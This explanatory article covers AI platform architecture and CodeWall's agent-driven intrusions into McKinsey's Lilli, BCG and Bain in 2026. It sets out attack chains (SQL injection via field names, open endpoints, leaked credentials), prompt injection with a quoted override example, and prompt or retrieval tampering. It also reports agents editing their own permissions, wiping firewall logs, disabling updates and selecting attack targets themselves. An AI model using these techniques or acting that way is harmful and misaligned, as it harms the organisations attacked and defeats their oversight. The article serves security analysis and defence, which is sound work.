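# AI agents that attack companies' chatbots and internal AI platforms, and what write access to production data adds

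## How an internal AI platform works, and what an intruder can read or change

An internal AI platform is an organisation's own system of chatbots, document search and AI tools for its staff or clients. A bank or consulting firm builds one so that employees can ask a language model questions and get answers drawn from the firm's own files, which public chatbots don't have. The platform therefore needs a lot of production data, which is the live data an organisation works with, as opposed to test copies.

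Someone who breaks into such a platform may gain read access, which lets them see data, or write access, which lets them add, change or delete it. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, an account by the security company CodeWall, made write access a concrete concern in March 2026. It describes how CodeWall's AI agent reached a writable database that held the instructions for the consulting firm's chatbot. CodeWall's software is an attacking agent, an AI system that plans and carries out an intrusion through many steps with little or no human direction. The AI systems on the target's side are deployed agents, which an organisation runs itself and has given tools, such as database queries or email.

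### One question's path

Suppose an employee asks an internal AI platform, "Which of our supplier contracts end in March, and how much notice do we have to give?" Platforms differ, but Microsoft's published template for building one on its cloud is detailed enough to trace the question from the screen to the places where data ends up.

The employee's question goes from the web page through a filter that inspects web traffic for common attacks. It then reaches the web application at an endpoint, an address where a program accepts requests from other programs. A platform has many endpoints, such as one for sending a message, another for uploading a file, and others for listing old conversations. Each has to authenticate and authorise the caller. Authentication establishes who someone is, and authorisation settles whether that person may do this particular thing, as Surapani, Kakitapelli and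 colleagues (2026) explain in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. If a developer forgets these checks on one endpoint, anybody who finds it can use it, even if the login page works properly.

The web application then sends the question to the deployed agent. It logs in to the agent with a service account, which is a login for software, rather than as the employee. Every request made through that account has the same permissions, no matter who makes it.

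The agent starts from its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each user's message. These might tell it to answer only from company documents, cite its sources and refuse to give legal advice. The platform has already split the company's documents into short passages and indexed them. In the next step, called retrieval, it searches that index for passages relevant to the question. For this question, it might find two paragraphs about notice periods in the purchasing handbook. The model receives the system prompt, the question and the passages as one continuous text.

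The handbook does not list the contracts themselves, so the model needs a tool to look them up. In a tool call, the model reads descriptions of the available tools and writes a structured request, in this case a query to the contracts database. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model. Surapani and colleagues treat the model's request as only a proposal, which another part of the system must approve or reject.

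Before the answer appears on the screen, the agent saves the question, the answer and a list of its sources to a database. This chat log lets the employee continue the conversation later.

In Microsoft's template, a single database holds the chat logs and the agent definitions, including the system prompt. A file store holds whatever users upload, and a search index holds the passages. One service account needs nearly full access to all three, including the right to change and delete data. The contracts stay in their own system, which the agent reaches through a separate connection. An identity service records who may log in.

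All agents in the same project share that one service account. A chatbot that answers questions about holidays has the same access as one that handles contracts, unless the company puts them in separate projects. Microsoft recommends separate projects for agents that need different data, following the principle of least privilege, which means giving each user, program or agent only the permissions its task requires. Shared accounts can also expose data without an intruder. Microsoft warns that its management portal runs many actions under the service's identity, so employees with limited roles may see other people's chats and the agents' definitions.

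Another design retrieves only what the individual user has permission to open. Microsoft says Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Outlook and similar programs, works this way. An intruder who steals one employee's login to such a system should get only what that employee can open, whereas an intruder who gains control of a broad service account gets everything the account can reach.

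### Text that turns into a command

Some intruders never steal a login at all. They send text that the system mistakes for an order.

Databases take commands in a language called SQL, which uses quotation marks to mark the start and end of a piece of text. A staff directory might build its search command by pasting whatever the user types between two such marks. If someone searches for O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the text after the O, the database reads "Brien" as part of the command, and the search fails with an error. This directory has a SQL injection fault, which lets text from a user run as part of a database command. An attacker can type text that works as a command, and it will run with the permissions of the directory's service account. If that account can write as well as read, the attacker can change records through the search box.

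The proper fix for this fault is to use parameterised queries. The program then sends the command and the user's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as an instruction.

Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection. A model reads text in a document, message or record and wrongly follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model does. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a fix as complete as parameterised queries are for SQL injection, because a language model has no separate channel for commands. It predicts the next piece of text from all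 the text so far, whoever wrote it.

Developers can make the attack harder, for instance by marking which parts of the text are data. Blocking known phrases does little, since an attacker can reword the instruction endlessly. David C prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. If the trick will sometimes work, it makes sense to limit what the deputy can do. He cites a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A model reading email from strangers would then have only the tools that a stranger should be allowed to use.

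Such measures are forms of input isolation, which keeps untrusted text from deciding what a deployed agent does. Isolation has a drawback, because an agent that ignored everything it read would be safe from prompt injection but not very useful. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a user who asks an agent to summarise an entry in a software team's issue tracker. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and summarises both. It has changed its plan because of something it read, and the user welcomes the change.

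Least privilege is also hard to apply to agents, because the permissions an agent needs change with each request. To post a comment on issue 745, it needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, it no longer needs write access. The developer of an ordinary phone app can list its permissions in advance because the app has a fixed purpose. Christodorescu and colleagues consider setting an agent's permissions safely for each task an unsolved problem.

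### Confidentiality and integrity

*Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines a loss of confidentiality as the unauthorised disclosure of information, and a loss of integrity as its unauthorised modification or destruction. Read access lets an intruder cause a loss of confidentiality, and write access lets them cause a loss of integrity.

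If an intruder copies the contracts database, a competitor may learn what the company pays its suppliers, but the contracts are still correct and the company can keep using them. If the intruder instead changes one contract's end date from March to May, nothing leaks, but the employee who asks about that contract gets a wrong answer. The company then misses its notice deadline and pays for another year of something it no longer wants.

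A company can't retrieve a stolen copy of its data, but it can restore a changed record from a backup. To do that, someone must notice the change and work out when it happened, because every later backup also contains it.

Data tampering is an unauthorised change to stored data, including prompts, documents and permission records. Write access is only the ability to make such a change, so proof that an intruder had it is not proof that they used it. But if a company keeps no record of changes, its statement that it found no tampering offers little reassurance.

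### What a reader learns and what a writer can cause

System prompts have the widest reach of anything on the platform, because rewriting one changes the chatbot's answers for every user at once. In Microsoft's account of a simpler chat design, the system prompt, a few model settings and the agent's connections to knowledge sources define how the agent behaves for all requests. An intruder who can only read a system prompt still learns what the chatbot must refuse and which sources it relies on, which helps in planning an attack.

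CodeWall, which sells automated security testing, lists what an intruder might do with that power: skew financial advice, have the chatbot slip confidential details into text that staff then paste into outside documents, or strip out the safety rules. CodeWall had not done any of these things itself. Whether a modified prompt leaves a log trail depends on how a company sets up its platform. CodeWall writes that it leaves none, which may well be true where nobody tracks changes to prompts. Microsoft advises customers to keep system prompts in source control, the system programmers use to record each change to their code. Anyone can then compare the live prompt with the approved version.

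An intruder who can read the passages kept for retrieval gets the substance of company documents, possibly including some the intruder could never have opened directly. With write access, the intruder can also make the platform misquote those documents to the company's own staff. For example, if the intruder changed "ninety days" to "thirty days" in one passage of the handbook index, the chatbot would give the wrong notice period and cite the handbook, which would still say ninety. This affects fewer answers than changing a system prompt would, because it matters only for questions that bring up that passage.

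An intruder with write access could also plant an instruction instead of a false fact, and it would stay in storage until someone's question retrieved it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app. An instruction hidden in a web page or document could make the app save it in long-term memory and then keep sending the user's conversations to an attacker's server. Repairing a damaged index may also be slow. The search service in Microsoft's template has no built-in way to restore one, so the company has to ask Microsoft for help or rebuild the index from a separate copy of the documents.

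Business data is the contracts, invoices, client records and project files that the platform draws on. An intruder who can change this data can harm people who never use the chatbot, because payroll and accounts work from the same records. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical attack on a purchasing agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The intruder compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's permissions, and then alters contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The attack needs only ordinary techniques and an agent with more access than its work requires.

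Permission records set out who may open or do what. An intruder who can read them can see which accounts are worth stealing, and one who can edit them can give an ordinary account the right to read every client file, even without write access to anything else. The same danger arises when an agent can edit its own limits. Christodorescu and colleagues report that a hidden instruction could make Amp, a coding agent, add commands to the list of those it was allowed to run without asking. ASD's ACSC advises organisations to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. It also points out that some systems check permissions only once, at start-up. On such a system, correcting a bad permission record may not shut the intruder out straight away.

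Chat logs record users' questions and the AI's answers. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft stores the user's prompt, the response and citations to the information it was based on. Anyone who reads these logs can see what staff are working on, often described more frankly than in a finished document. Someone who edits a chat log might also influence the next answer, because the platform feeds earlier messages back to the model when a user resumes a conversation.

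Audit logs record which account did what and when, and investigators depend on them. An intruder with write access to the logs can erase the evidence of everything else they did. In another scenario from ASD's ACSC, a company gives broad write access to its files to an agent that installs software updates. An insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The guidance recommends that agents have no write access to logs. Even an unaltered log can mislead investigators if an intruder acts through a trusted agent, because the entries show the agent's name and look like normal business.

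### Three situations that reports often merge

An AI agent hacking a company is different from a company's AI agent being hacked, and both are different from an AI agent causing damage with no hacker involved.

In the first, an attacking agent breaks into an AI platform. The attacking agent has the same basic parts as a deployed one. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus software that equips it with tools. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as one that sends web requests and another that runs commands. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the model chooses another step. This repeats until the model reaches the goal, the budget runs out or a person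 stops it. A simple scanning program works through a fixed list of tests, whereas an agent can act on an unexpected result. CodeWall's agent read a database's error messages, each of which revealed a little more about the command behind it, and adjusted its next attempt accordingly.

An attacker may get into the platform through a flaw that has nothing to do with AI, such as an endpoint without a login check. A patient human could have exploited the same flaw, and an ordinary software fix would close it. An AI agent changes how quickly the flaw is found and how much labour that takes. The size of the change depends on who picked the target and whether anyone stepped in along the way.

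A person can also take over an organisation's AI tool by stealing an employee's login, or by sending a document that contains a prompt injection, which requires no login. Either way, the intruder acts with the tool's permissions and doesn't need any AI of their own. Better protection for staff accounts helps against stolen logins but not against prompt injection. One intrusion can involve both an attacking agent and a hijacked tool, if the attacking agent gets in and then starts giving orders to the organisation's deployed agent.

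Finally, a deployed agent can do harm with the permissions it was given, without any intruder. NIST lists as a separate risk that a model nobody has tampered with may still threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent tasked with keeping a system running as much as possible, which disables security updates because they require a restart. A login check would not have stopped the agent, because it was properly logged in, but an account without permission to disable updates would have.

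## McKinsey's Lilli: system prompts in a writable database

McKinsey built the first version of Lilli, its internal AI platform, in about five weeks in the spring of 2023. After a trial with 200 employees, it opened the platform to the whole firm by October, according to McKinsey's *Building Lilli at the speed of change*. Consultants use Lilli to chat, analyse documents and search decades of the firm's research. Jacky Wright, then McKinsey's chief technology and platform officer, told the news site The Stack that Lilli searches stored passages by keyword and by meaning, ranks the results a second time, and drops those that aren't relevant to the question. A language model then writes an answer that cites the source documents.

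On 28 February 2026, CodeWall's attacking agent reached the production database behind Lilli. Nearly every detail of how it got there comes from CodeWall. Its founder, Paul Price, told the Financial Times that he was the company's only employee (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*). He also said on the forum Hacker News that a language model had used the agent's findings to write most of the factual content in CodeWall's post. McKinsey confirmed that Lilli had a vulnerability, but its short public statement contains no technical detail.

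### Two hours from a domain name to the database

Price told The Stack that he asked a model for high-profile organisations that met a few criteria, including having a public vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains how outsiders may look for and report security flaws. The model proposed McKinsey, citing its policy and recent updates to Lilli. Although Price had set the criteria, CodeWall writes that its agent suggested McKinsey by itself. It predicts that agents choosing their own targets will become normal.

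The agent started with McKinsey's domain name and no login. It found the documentation for Lilli's endpoints, which McKinsey had left open to the public. An intruder can use such documentation to learn what each endpoint does and how to format a request to it. CodeWall counted more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which did not require a login.

One of those 22 endpoints saved users' searches to the database. Requests to it contained field names and their values. The endpoint handled the values safely, but it pasted the field names straight into a SQL command.

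The agent noticed that the field names it sent came back word for word in the database's error messages, a sign that they had become part of the command. It adjusted its request and tried again, fifteen times in all, until the database began to return live data. When the first real employee identifier appeared, the agent wrote "WOW!" in its reasoning.

The agent then combined the SQL injection with a second fault, which was that Lilli in places did not check whether the caller was authorised to see a record. This let the agent read individual employees' search histories. CodeWall documented 27 findings that day. It says the agent had full read and write access within two hours, and Price told The Stack that the model usage cost $20.

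The security analyst Edward Kiledjian, in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up*, finds this chain of faults plausible but questions the two-hour timeline. Blind SQL injection is usually slow because the attacker can't see the data directly and has to infer it a little at a time. Detailed error messages speed it up, and Lilli's apparently did. Still, Kiledjian thinks CodeWall gives too little detail to establish full access in fifteen rounds and two hours.

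### Why a placeholder protects a value but not a field name

Lilli's endpoint used parameterised queries for the values, with a placeholder in the command for each one. A simplified template for saving a search shows why that was not enough:

```
INSERT INTO searches (FIELD_NAME) VALUES (?)
```

The question mark is a placeholder for the user's value. The database parses the command before it receives that value, so an apostrophe in the value can't change the command.

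A field name can't be supplied later in the same way. The database needs the column's name before it can check that the column exists and that the account may use it. A program that lets the field name vary therefore has to put it into the text of the command, in place of FIELD_NAME, before sending it. The name "topic" works, but "top)ic" causes an error because the bracket closes the list of columns too early and the database tries to read "ic" as part of the command. Someone who knows SQL can write a field name that produces a working command instead of an error.

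Michael D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes web security guidance, warns developers that placeholders don't protect table names, column names or the choice of sort order.

The fix is to accept only field names on a fixed list, such as "topic" and "language", and reject all others. When a request contains "topic", the program writes the column name from its own list into the command, so none of the user's text gets in. The match should be exact, because a filter that looks for suspicious characters depends on the developer having thought of all of them.

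Kiledjian says most security testing concentrates on values, so a fault in the field names is easy to miss. ZAP, a widely used free scanner, did not find the fault when CodeWall ran it against Lilli. Price says McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the fault for more than two years. But Lilli may not have been open to the internet for all of that time. An anonymous Hacker News commenter who claimed inside knowledge wrote that about a year earlier, staff could reach Lilli only through the company's private network.

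A correct list of field names would have fixed this vulnerability. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage even without that fix. An endpoint that saves searches only needs to add rows to one table, and a service account with only that permission could not have changed a system prompt. If CodeWall is right about what the agent could change, the endpoint's account had far more access than it needed.

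### What was reachable, accessed and taken

CodeWall gave these figures for what the agent found:

| Type of data | Number claimed |
|---|---|
| Chat messages, stored as plain text | 46.5 million |
| Files | 728,000 |
| User accounts | 57,000 |
| AI assistants | 384,000 |
| Workspaces | 94,000 |
| Prompt and model configurations | 95, across 12 types of model |
| Passages stored for retrieval | 3.68 million |

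The figure of 46.5 million messages is at least believable. It averages about 1.6 million a month over the 29 months since the whole firm got access, or 800,000 prompts a month if each got one answer. McKinsey has said that Lilli handles more than 500,000 prompts a month. The 57,000 accounts exceed McKinsey's workforce of about 43,000, and a commenter on Hacker News suggested that former employees make up the difference.

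Kiledjian separates data that an intruder could have reached, data the intruder accessed, and data the intruder took away. A database can count 46.5 million messages and return only the total. In that case every message was within reach, but the intruder has not read or copied any of them. Kiledjian can't tell whether CodeWall's figures are records that the agent retrieved, counts of this kind, or a mixture.

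CodeWall accessed some live data, since it mentions an employee identifier and individual search histories. It says it accessed only what it needed to confirm each fault and judge its scope. It does not say how many messages the agent opened.

CodeWall says the names of the 728,000 files were sensitive in themselves and implies that anyone who had them could download the files, though it does not claim to have downloaded any. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the files were stored separately and were "never at risk". Both accounts could be partly right, because an intruder with a file's address can download the file only if the storage system doesn't check who is requesting it.

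In its statement of 11 March 2026, McKinsey wrote that it had fixed the vulnerability within hours. It also wrote that its investigation, with the help of an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party accessed client data or confidential client information. McKinsey made no comment on staff messages, user accounts or system prompts, and did not say which logs the investigators had or how far back they went. If consultants discussed client work in their chats, as CodeWall says they did, McKinsey's finding would be hard to reconcile with anyone having read the messages widely, and much more consistent with an agent that mostly counted them.

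The evidence for write access is weaker than the evidence for read access. CodeWall says the SQL injection was not read-only, and that an attacker "could have rewritten" Lilli's prompts with one database command. It does not say that it altered a prompt, and it published no harmless test change as proof that it could. The faulty endpoint did write to the database, which supports the claim, but permission to save a search does not mean permission to edit the prompts. Many programs that connect to databases also block a second command hidden inside the first. Kiledjian notes that CodeWall gave no evidence of the limits of the account's privileges.

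Some commentators have claimed more than CodeWall did. Rajat Rai, security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, referred to "95 writable system prompts" in a comment that The Stack quoted. CodeWall never says that all 95 were prompts an intruder could edit. It lists the 95 configurations among the things its agent found beyond the database, and says separately that Lilli's system prompts were in the database.

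D'Angelo, whose company Promptfoo makes tools for testing AI applications, reasonably argues that outsiders cannot confirm every number or step without the exact requests, but that the public record supports the general account of the incident.

### What a changed system prompt could do

Suppose Lilli's system prompt included an instruction to give the full range whenever sources differ on the size of a market, and an intruder changed this to "give the highest figure". A consultant asks how big the European heat pump market is, and Lilli retrieves two passages, one estimating €4 billion a year and the other €6 billion. The consultant would have seen both numbers under the original prompt, but now sees only €6 billion. The answer cites a real document that contains that figure, so checking the citation would not reveal anything wrong.

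The intruder could also write a narrower instruction, such as to favour a certain supplier whenever a question mentions it. Few employees would see its effect, and anyone who tested the chatbot with other questions would find it working normally.

A new prompt still can't make the model reveal a document that the platform never passes to it. If the platform retrieves only what the employee may open, deleting a line about confidentiality won't expose other people's files, but it will if that line was their only protection. The model may also refuse an instruction that goes against its training, though it is unlikely to refuse one to favor high market estimates.

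Altered instructions of this sort have turned up in a coding agent. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes Haiou, a package for bypassing restrictions on OpenAI's Codex. The security company Check Point found that Haiou also changes the agent's trusted instructions so that the agent keeps inserting advertisements for another company's AI service. Haiou does this with plain text and configuration files rather than a conventional malicious program.

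### How many answers a change could affect

McKinsey's figure of 500,000 prompts a month allows a rough estimate. Assume that each prompt gets one answer, that a month has 30 days, and that every answer depends on the altered system prompt:

500,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 16,700 answers a day

For that volume of use, this is an upper bound, because Lilli had 95 configurations and an intruder might change only one. Each configuration would account for about 175 answers a day on average, but use was almost certainly uneven. The configuration behind the main chat window probably handled a large share of the traffic, while others may have served small tools that hardly anyone used.

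Many of the 16,700 answers written under the altered instructions would also be the same as before, because an instruction about market estimates doesn't affect a request to translate an email. The number of misleading answers would therefore be smaller than 16,700.

The change would still spread fast. D'Angelo reports McKinsey's figure that 72 per cent of the firm was active on Lilli. That is about 31,000 people, who would each send about 16 prompts a month, or one every two days. If the intruder changed the main prompt on a Monday, most regular users would probably have received an answer based on the altered version by the end of the week.

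An altered retrieval passage would reach far fewer answers. If Lilli used ten passages for each answer, a number chosen only for illustration, it would retrieve passages five million times a month from a store of 3.68 million. The average passage would appear in one or two answers a month. A popular one, such as a summary of the firm's travel policy, might appear in hundreds, and many others in none.

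An altered passage also has to get through Lilli's second ranking and its relevance filter before it can affect an answer. Even then, a careful reader who opens the cited document may notice that it does not match the answer. But an intruder who wants to mislead one project team might prefer this method because few other people would see the change. CodeWall says that anyone could have read Lilli's passages but does not say that its agent could have edited them.

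### An AI failure or ordinary application security

The programmer Simon Willison was a little disappointed by CodeWall's post. He had hoped for a famous example of prompt injection at a well-known company, but wrote in the Hacker News discussion that this was "a run-of-the-mill SQL injection", although an AI agent had discovered it. Kiledjian likewise calls the breach a conventional application security failure on a platform that happened to run AI, and thinks the phrase "AI platform hack" is mainly good marketing.

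McKinsey's repairs support this view. According to CodeWall's timeline, McKinsey closed the unprotected endpoints on 2 March, took a development environment offline and blocked public access to the documentation. None of these changes involved the language model, and the same faults in a payroll system would have needed the same fixes.

In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, Rehme, Piontek and Marx of the security company SRLabs set out to show that an intruder doesn't need an AI agent either. The news about McKinsey had prompted them to examine another large organisation's AI assistant. Its developers had left a debugging feature switched on, so a faulty request produced an error page that included the administrator's password. With that password, the researchers could read every conversation and change the assistant's configuration without having to trick the model. They also found login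 tokens that gave access to the profiles of millions of current and former employees.

Two incident trackers count the Lilli case as an AI incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that classifies news reports automatically. Its entry, *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026), counts the case because one AI system attacked another. The AI Incident Database, in *Incident 1412*, lists it as an incident rather than a vulnerability because CodeWall reported access to a live system. Neither entry adds independent evidence, and the only report linked from *Incident 1412* is CodeWall's own post.

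These views are closer than they sound. The way in was an ordinary software fault, and people who describe it that way are right about how to prevent the next one. But while an intruder who can edit the database in most applications can falsify records, in Lilli, if CodeWall is correct, they could also have changed how the chatbot answered questions about unaltered records. D'Angelo says the AI-specific part was the "blast radius", meaning how far the damage could spread, and recommends treating prompts and retrieval settings as controlled configuration, with the same care as program code.

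It is harder to judge how much the attacking agent contributed. It quickly and cheaply found a fault that a standard scanner had missed. Willison commented that ordinary coding agents already give surprisingly good results when asked to test a web application, so CodeWall's tool may not be very unusual. In the SRLabs case, people achieved a similar takeover by hand, but they exploited a much more obvious mistake. The closest to a direct comparison is Price's remark that human testers had examined Lilli and missed the fault, which McKinsey's statement neither confirms nor denies.

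### Whether a changed prompt "leaves no log trail"

CodeWall says a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Its reasoning is that an intruder who takes over a server usually alters files or starts unfamiliar programs, which security software looks for, while editing a prompt involves neither.

Kiledjian considers that too absolute. Whether a company can detect the change depends on whether it logs database commands, keeps earlier versions of its prompts, and monitors for unusual activity. The attack CodeWall describes would have involved a web request and a database command, and a company can log both.

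A company may not log everything it can, though. Web servers typically record the address of a request but not its contents, where the field names would be. By default, PostgreSQL, a widely used database, logs commands that fail but not those that succeed. With these settings, the logs would show the fifteen failed attempts but not the successful change to the prompt. CodeWall doesn't name the database that Lilli used or describe its settings.

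DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) retells the story with a small correction, saying that the change would have left no "conventional" log trail. Kiledjian accepts that controls on prompts are immature in many organisations. McKinsey's forensic investigators must have had some records, or their finding would mean very little. But the finding concerned access to client data, and it is unknown whether those records would also have revealed an edited prompt.

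### Whether McKinsey had authorised the test

McKinsey had not hired CodeWall. The Stack asked Price whether he feared legal trouble, and he said CodeWall had followed McKinsey's disclosure policy, which "in our view" counts as explicit authorisation to test within its guidelines. He had reported the faults immediately and asked for safe harbour, a promise from the company not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith.

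Kiledjian objects that a disclosure policy does not give blanket permission to explore a production database. McKinsey runs its disclosure programme through HackerOne, which connects companies with outside security researchers. Kiledjian found no confirmation, in CodeWall's post or in independent reporting, that the programme covered Lilli. DHInsights later updated its article to say the hack was part of this programme, which invites researchers to probe "designated" McKinsey systems, but did not say whether Lilli was one of them.

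HackerOne's standard safe harbour protects research done solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. But HackerOne also says that adopting a safe harbour does not change which systems a programme covers, and it tells researchers to clear up borderline cases before they act. Price has a good case if Lilli was on McKinsey's list, but the policy helps him much less if it was not.

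Companies' disclosure policies differ widely on whether they authorise testing. GitHub, which hosts software projects, treats research that follows its policy as "authorized" under the main US computer crime law. McKinsey's competitor Oliver Wyman invites people to report flaws but does not authorise active testing without prior written approval. An agent that searched only for companies with a disclosure policy could return both. CodeWall says the model cited McKinsey's policy when it suggested the firm, but does not say whether the model or Price checked that Lilli was in scope.

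Some policies also specify when a researcher must stop. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US government aid agency, excludes any system its policy doesn't list and requires testers to stop and notify it as soon as they discover exposed nonpublic data. Under that stopping rule, the Lilli test would have had to end at the first employee identifier. CodeWall told the Financial Times that its agent automatically stopped trying to access files and reported the problems once it discovered them. But by CodeWall's own account, the agent went on from that identifier to establish the full scale of the exposure. If McKinsey's policy has a stopping rule, that rule would determine whether this was acceptable.

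Criminal prosecution is a separate risk. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer charge people for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. Companies can still sue, however, and the policy does not apply in other countries.

Most disclosure policies were written for human researchers, and many restrict automated tools. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) examined 590 programmes, of which 131 banned automated testing, 198 discouraged or limited it, 259 did not mention it, and two expressly allowed it. These figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search, and pwnkit makes its own testing agent. Even so, an operator who points an agent at a company just because it has a disclosure policy will often break that policy.

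Kiledjian worries most about letting the agent choose its target. He thinks this raises serious questions about control and liability, even if the agent considers only organisations with disclosure policies. By Price's account, he set the criteria and could have rejected the agent's suggestion, which partly answers the concern but also leaves him responsible for checking the scope. The issue persisted, as CodeWall's *Research & News* page lists accounts of intrusions at BCG and Bain within the next five weeks.

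Kiledjian also thinks CodeWall published too soon. Its post came nine days after the discovery, which he considers too little time for a full forensic review, a search for similar faults, and a check that nobody else had exploited this one earlier. Price replies that McKinsey's team proofread and amended the post and agreed to the publication date. Even if that is true, McKinsey could have agreed before finishing its investigation.

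HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026), introduced on 11 May 2026, require companies that take part in its programmes to identify themselves and accept responsibility for everything done through their accounts. The companies may not publicise their participation in a programme without the customer's prior written approval. They also need permission before they put a customer's confidential information into a third party's AI tool, which could be a problem for a security company whose agent runs on another company's model.

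## BCG and Bain: service accounts that could change business data

After publishing its post about McKinsey's Lilli on 9 March 2026, CodeWall fed data on the response into its research agent and asked who else was likely to have the same problems. The agent picked Boston Consulting Group (BCG), on the grounds that the big consulting firms were building similar products at the same time with similar technology. CodeWall agreed, and on 12 March its attacking agent began examining BCG and a third consultancy, Bain & Company. It got into both. CodeWall published *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* on 31 March and *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* on 13 April.

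### An open query tool at BCG

The agent started with only BCG's name and found thousands of the firm's web addresses, most of which led to login pages. The BCG X Portal, a site for the firm's data and AI tools, had public documentation for all 372 of its endpoints. The agent worked through them and found a few that did not require a login.

One of these BCG endpoints ran any SQL query it received and returned the results. CodeWall describes it as an internal tool for analysts. Running SQL was its purpose, so this was not SQL injection. The endpoint needed a login check, and the fix for Lilli's field names would not have helped.

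The endpoint led to a data warehouse, a large database that gathers data from many sources for analysis. It held 3.17 trillion rows, or 131.2 terabytes. CodeWall itemised part of it:

| Type of data | Rows claimed |
|---|---|
| Workforce data for analysing acquisition targets | 201 billion |
| Employees' skills | 12.8 billion |
| People joining and leaving companies | 8.7 billion |
| Pay benchmarks by job, company, place and year | 7.8 billion |
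| Consumer purchase receipts | 3 billion |
| Companies' spending on cloud services | 1.87 billion |
| Individual job histories | 553 million |
| Pay records | 252 million |

These add up to about 236 billion rows, or 7 per cent of the total, and CodeWall does not describe the rest. One person's career could fill many rows, because the records of people joining and leaving companies are monthly snapshots going back years.

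According to CodeWall, BCG had licensed most of the data from outside vendors. CodeWall also found information about BCG itself, including staff names, login times, senior partners' pay, and the client cases that 399 people in the firm's data science division were working on.

The service account behind the endpoint had "full write privileges", so an intruder could have changed the pay and acquisition data as well as read it. CodeWall does not report changing any data or explain how it determined the account's permissions. Most databases will list an account's permissions on request, so the agent could have checked them without reading or changing any records.

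### A password in Bain's web code

Bain's Pyxis platform has a chatbot and analyses consumer transaction data that Bain gets from a third-party supplier. Part of the firm's private equity team uses Pyxis for due diligence (checking a business before investing in it), according to AI Directory's *Hacker says it accessed Bain Pyxis AI tool using public code*, a summary of a Financial Times report.

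A browser has to download a web page's code to display the page, so anyone can read that code. The code for Pyxis contained a username and password. CodeWall's agent found them and had logged in within 18 minutes. CodeWall supposes that a developer added the login to a settings file, that the settings accidentally ended up in the public code, and that the password had probably been there for months.

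The login opened a dashboard with some reports and the chatbot, none of it very sensitive. The agent kept looking and found an endpoint with a SQL injection vulnerability, which returned data from the production database in its error messages. The service account behind this endpoint had hundreds of permissions and roles, with read and write access across 11 databases.

CodeWall reports that the agent could see 159 billion rows of consumer transactions, with coded identifiers in place of customers' names, and 9,989 conversations with the chatbot. Some of the chatbot's users worked for Bain's clients, including one who asked how many customers one company had lost to another. The agent could also see the chatbot's system prompt, which any logged-in user could obtain through data attached to a conversation. CodeWall does not claim that it could edit the prompt.

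### How an intruder inherits a service account's permissions

Suppose a BCG analyst wants the median pay of accountants in Madrid. The analyst's browser sends a query to the endpoint, where a program logs in to the warehouse with its service account and passes the query on. The warehouse runs the query if the service account has permission to run it.

Commands sent through the endpoint reach the warehouse from the same service account, whether the analyst or a stranger sent them. That account has permission to delete the pay table, so a stranger could delete it by sending the command. Only the endpoint could have distinguished the analyst from a stranger, and it did not require a login.

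Pyxis required a login, and the leaked username could open a dashboard. But once the agent could insert its own SQL into the endpoint's commands, it had the permissions of the database account, which were far wider. If the endpoint accepted requests from any logged-in user, a client's employee with an ordinary Pyxis login could have done the same.

The harm from a missing login check depends heavily on what the platform's service account is allowed to do, and most users don't know that account exists. An analyst looking up pay figures doesn't need to change them, and if the service account had been read-only, an attacker could have read BCG's data but not changed it.

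### From a changed figure to a client's decision

Suppose a retailer asks its consultants what to pay data analysts in Warsaw. An intruder has changed the median salary in the data warehouse from 120,000 złoty a year to 105,000. A consultant asks a chatbot, which queries the warehouse, reports 105,000 and correctly cites the warehouse as its source. The consultant puts the number on a slide, and the retailer bases its salary range on it. Over the next year, the retailer loses candidates to competitors and has no reason to suspect that someone altered the data.

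The chatbot worked correctly in this example. Its system prompt is intact, it wrote the right query, and it reported the result accurately.

Changing a figure used to value an acquisition could cost much more. Suppose 30 per cent of a 400-person company's staff leave each year, and an intruder changes the figure to 12 per cent. The company then appears to replace 48 people a year instead of 120. If each replacement costs €50,000, its annual costs look €3.6 million lower than they are. A buyer who values companies at ten times their annual profit would overvalue this one by €36 million.

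A careful buyer would ask for the company's own payroll records before signing, which would probably expose the error. The danger may be greater earlier, when consultants screen hundreds of companies to make a shortlist. An intruder could make a good candidate look bad at that stage, and few people recheck companies they have ruled out.

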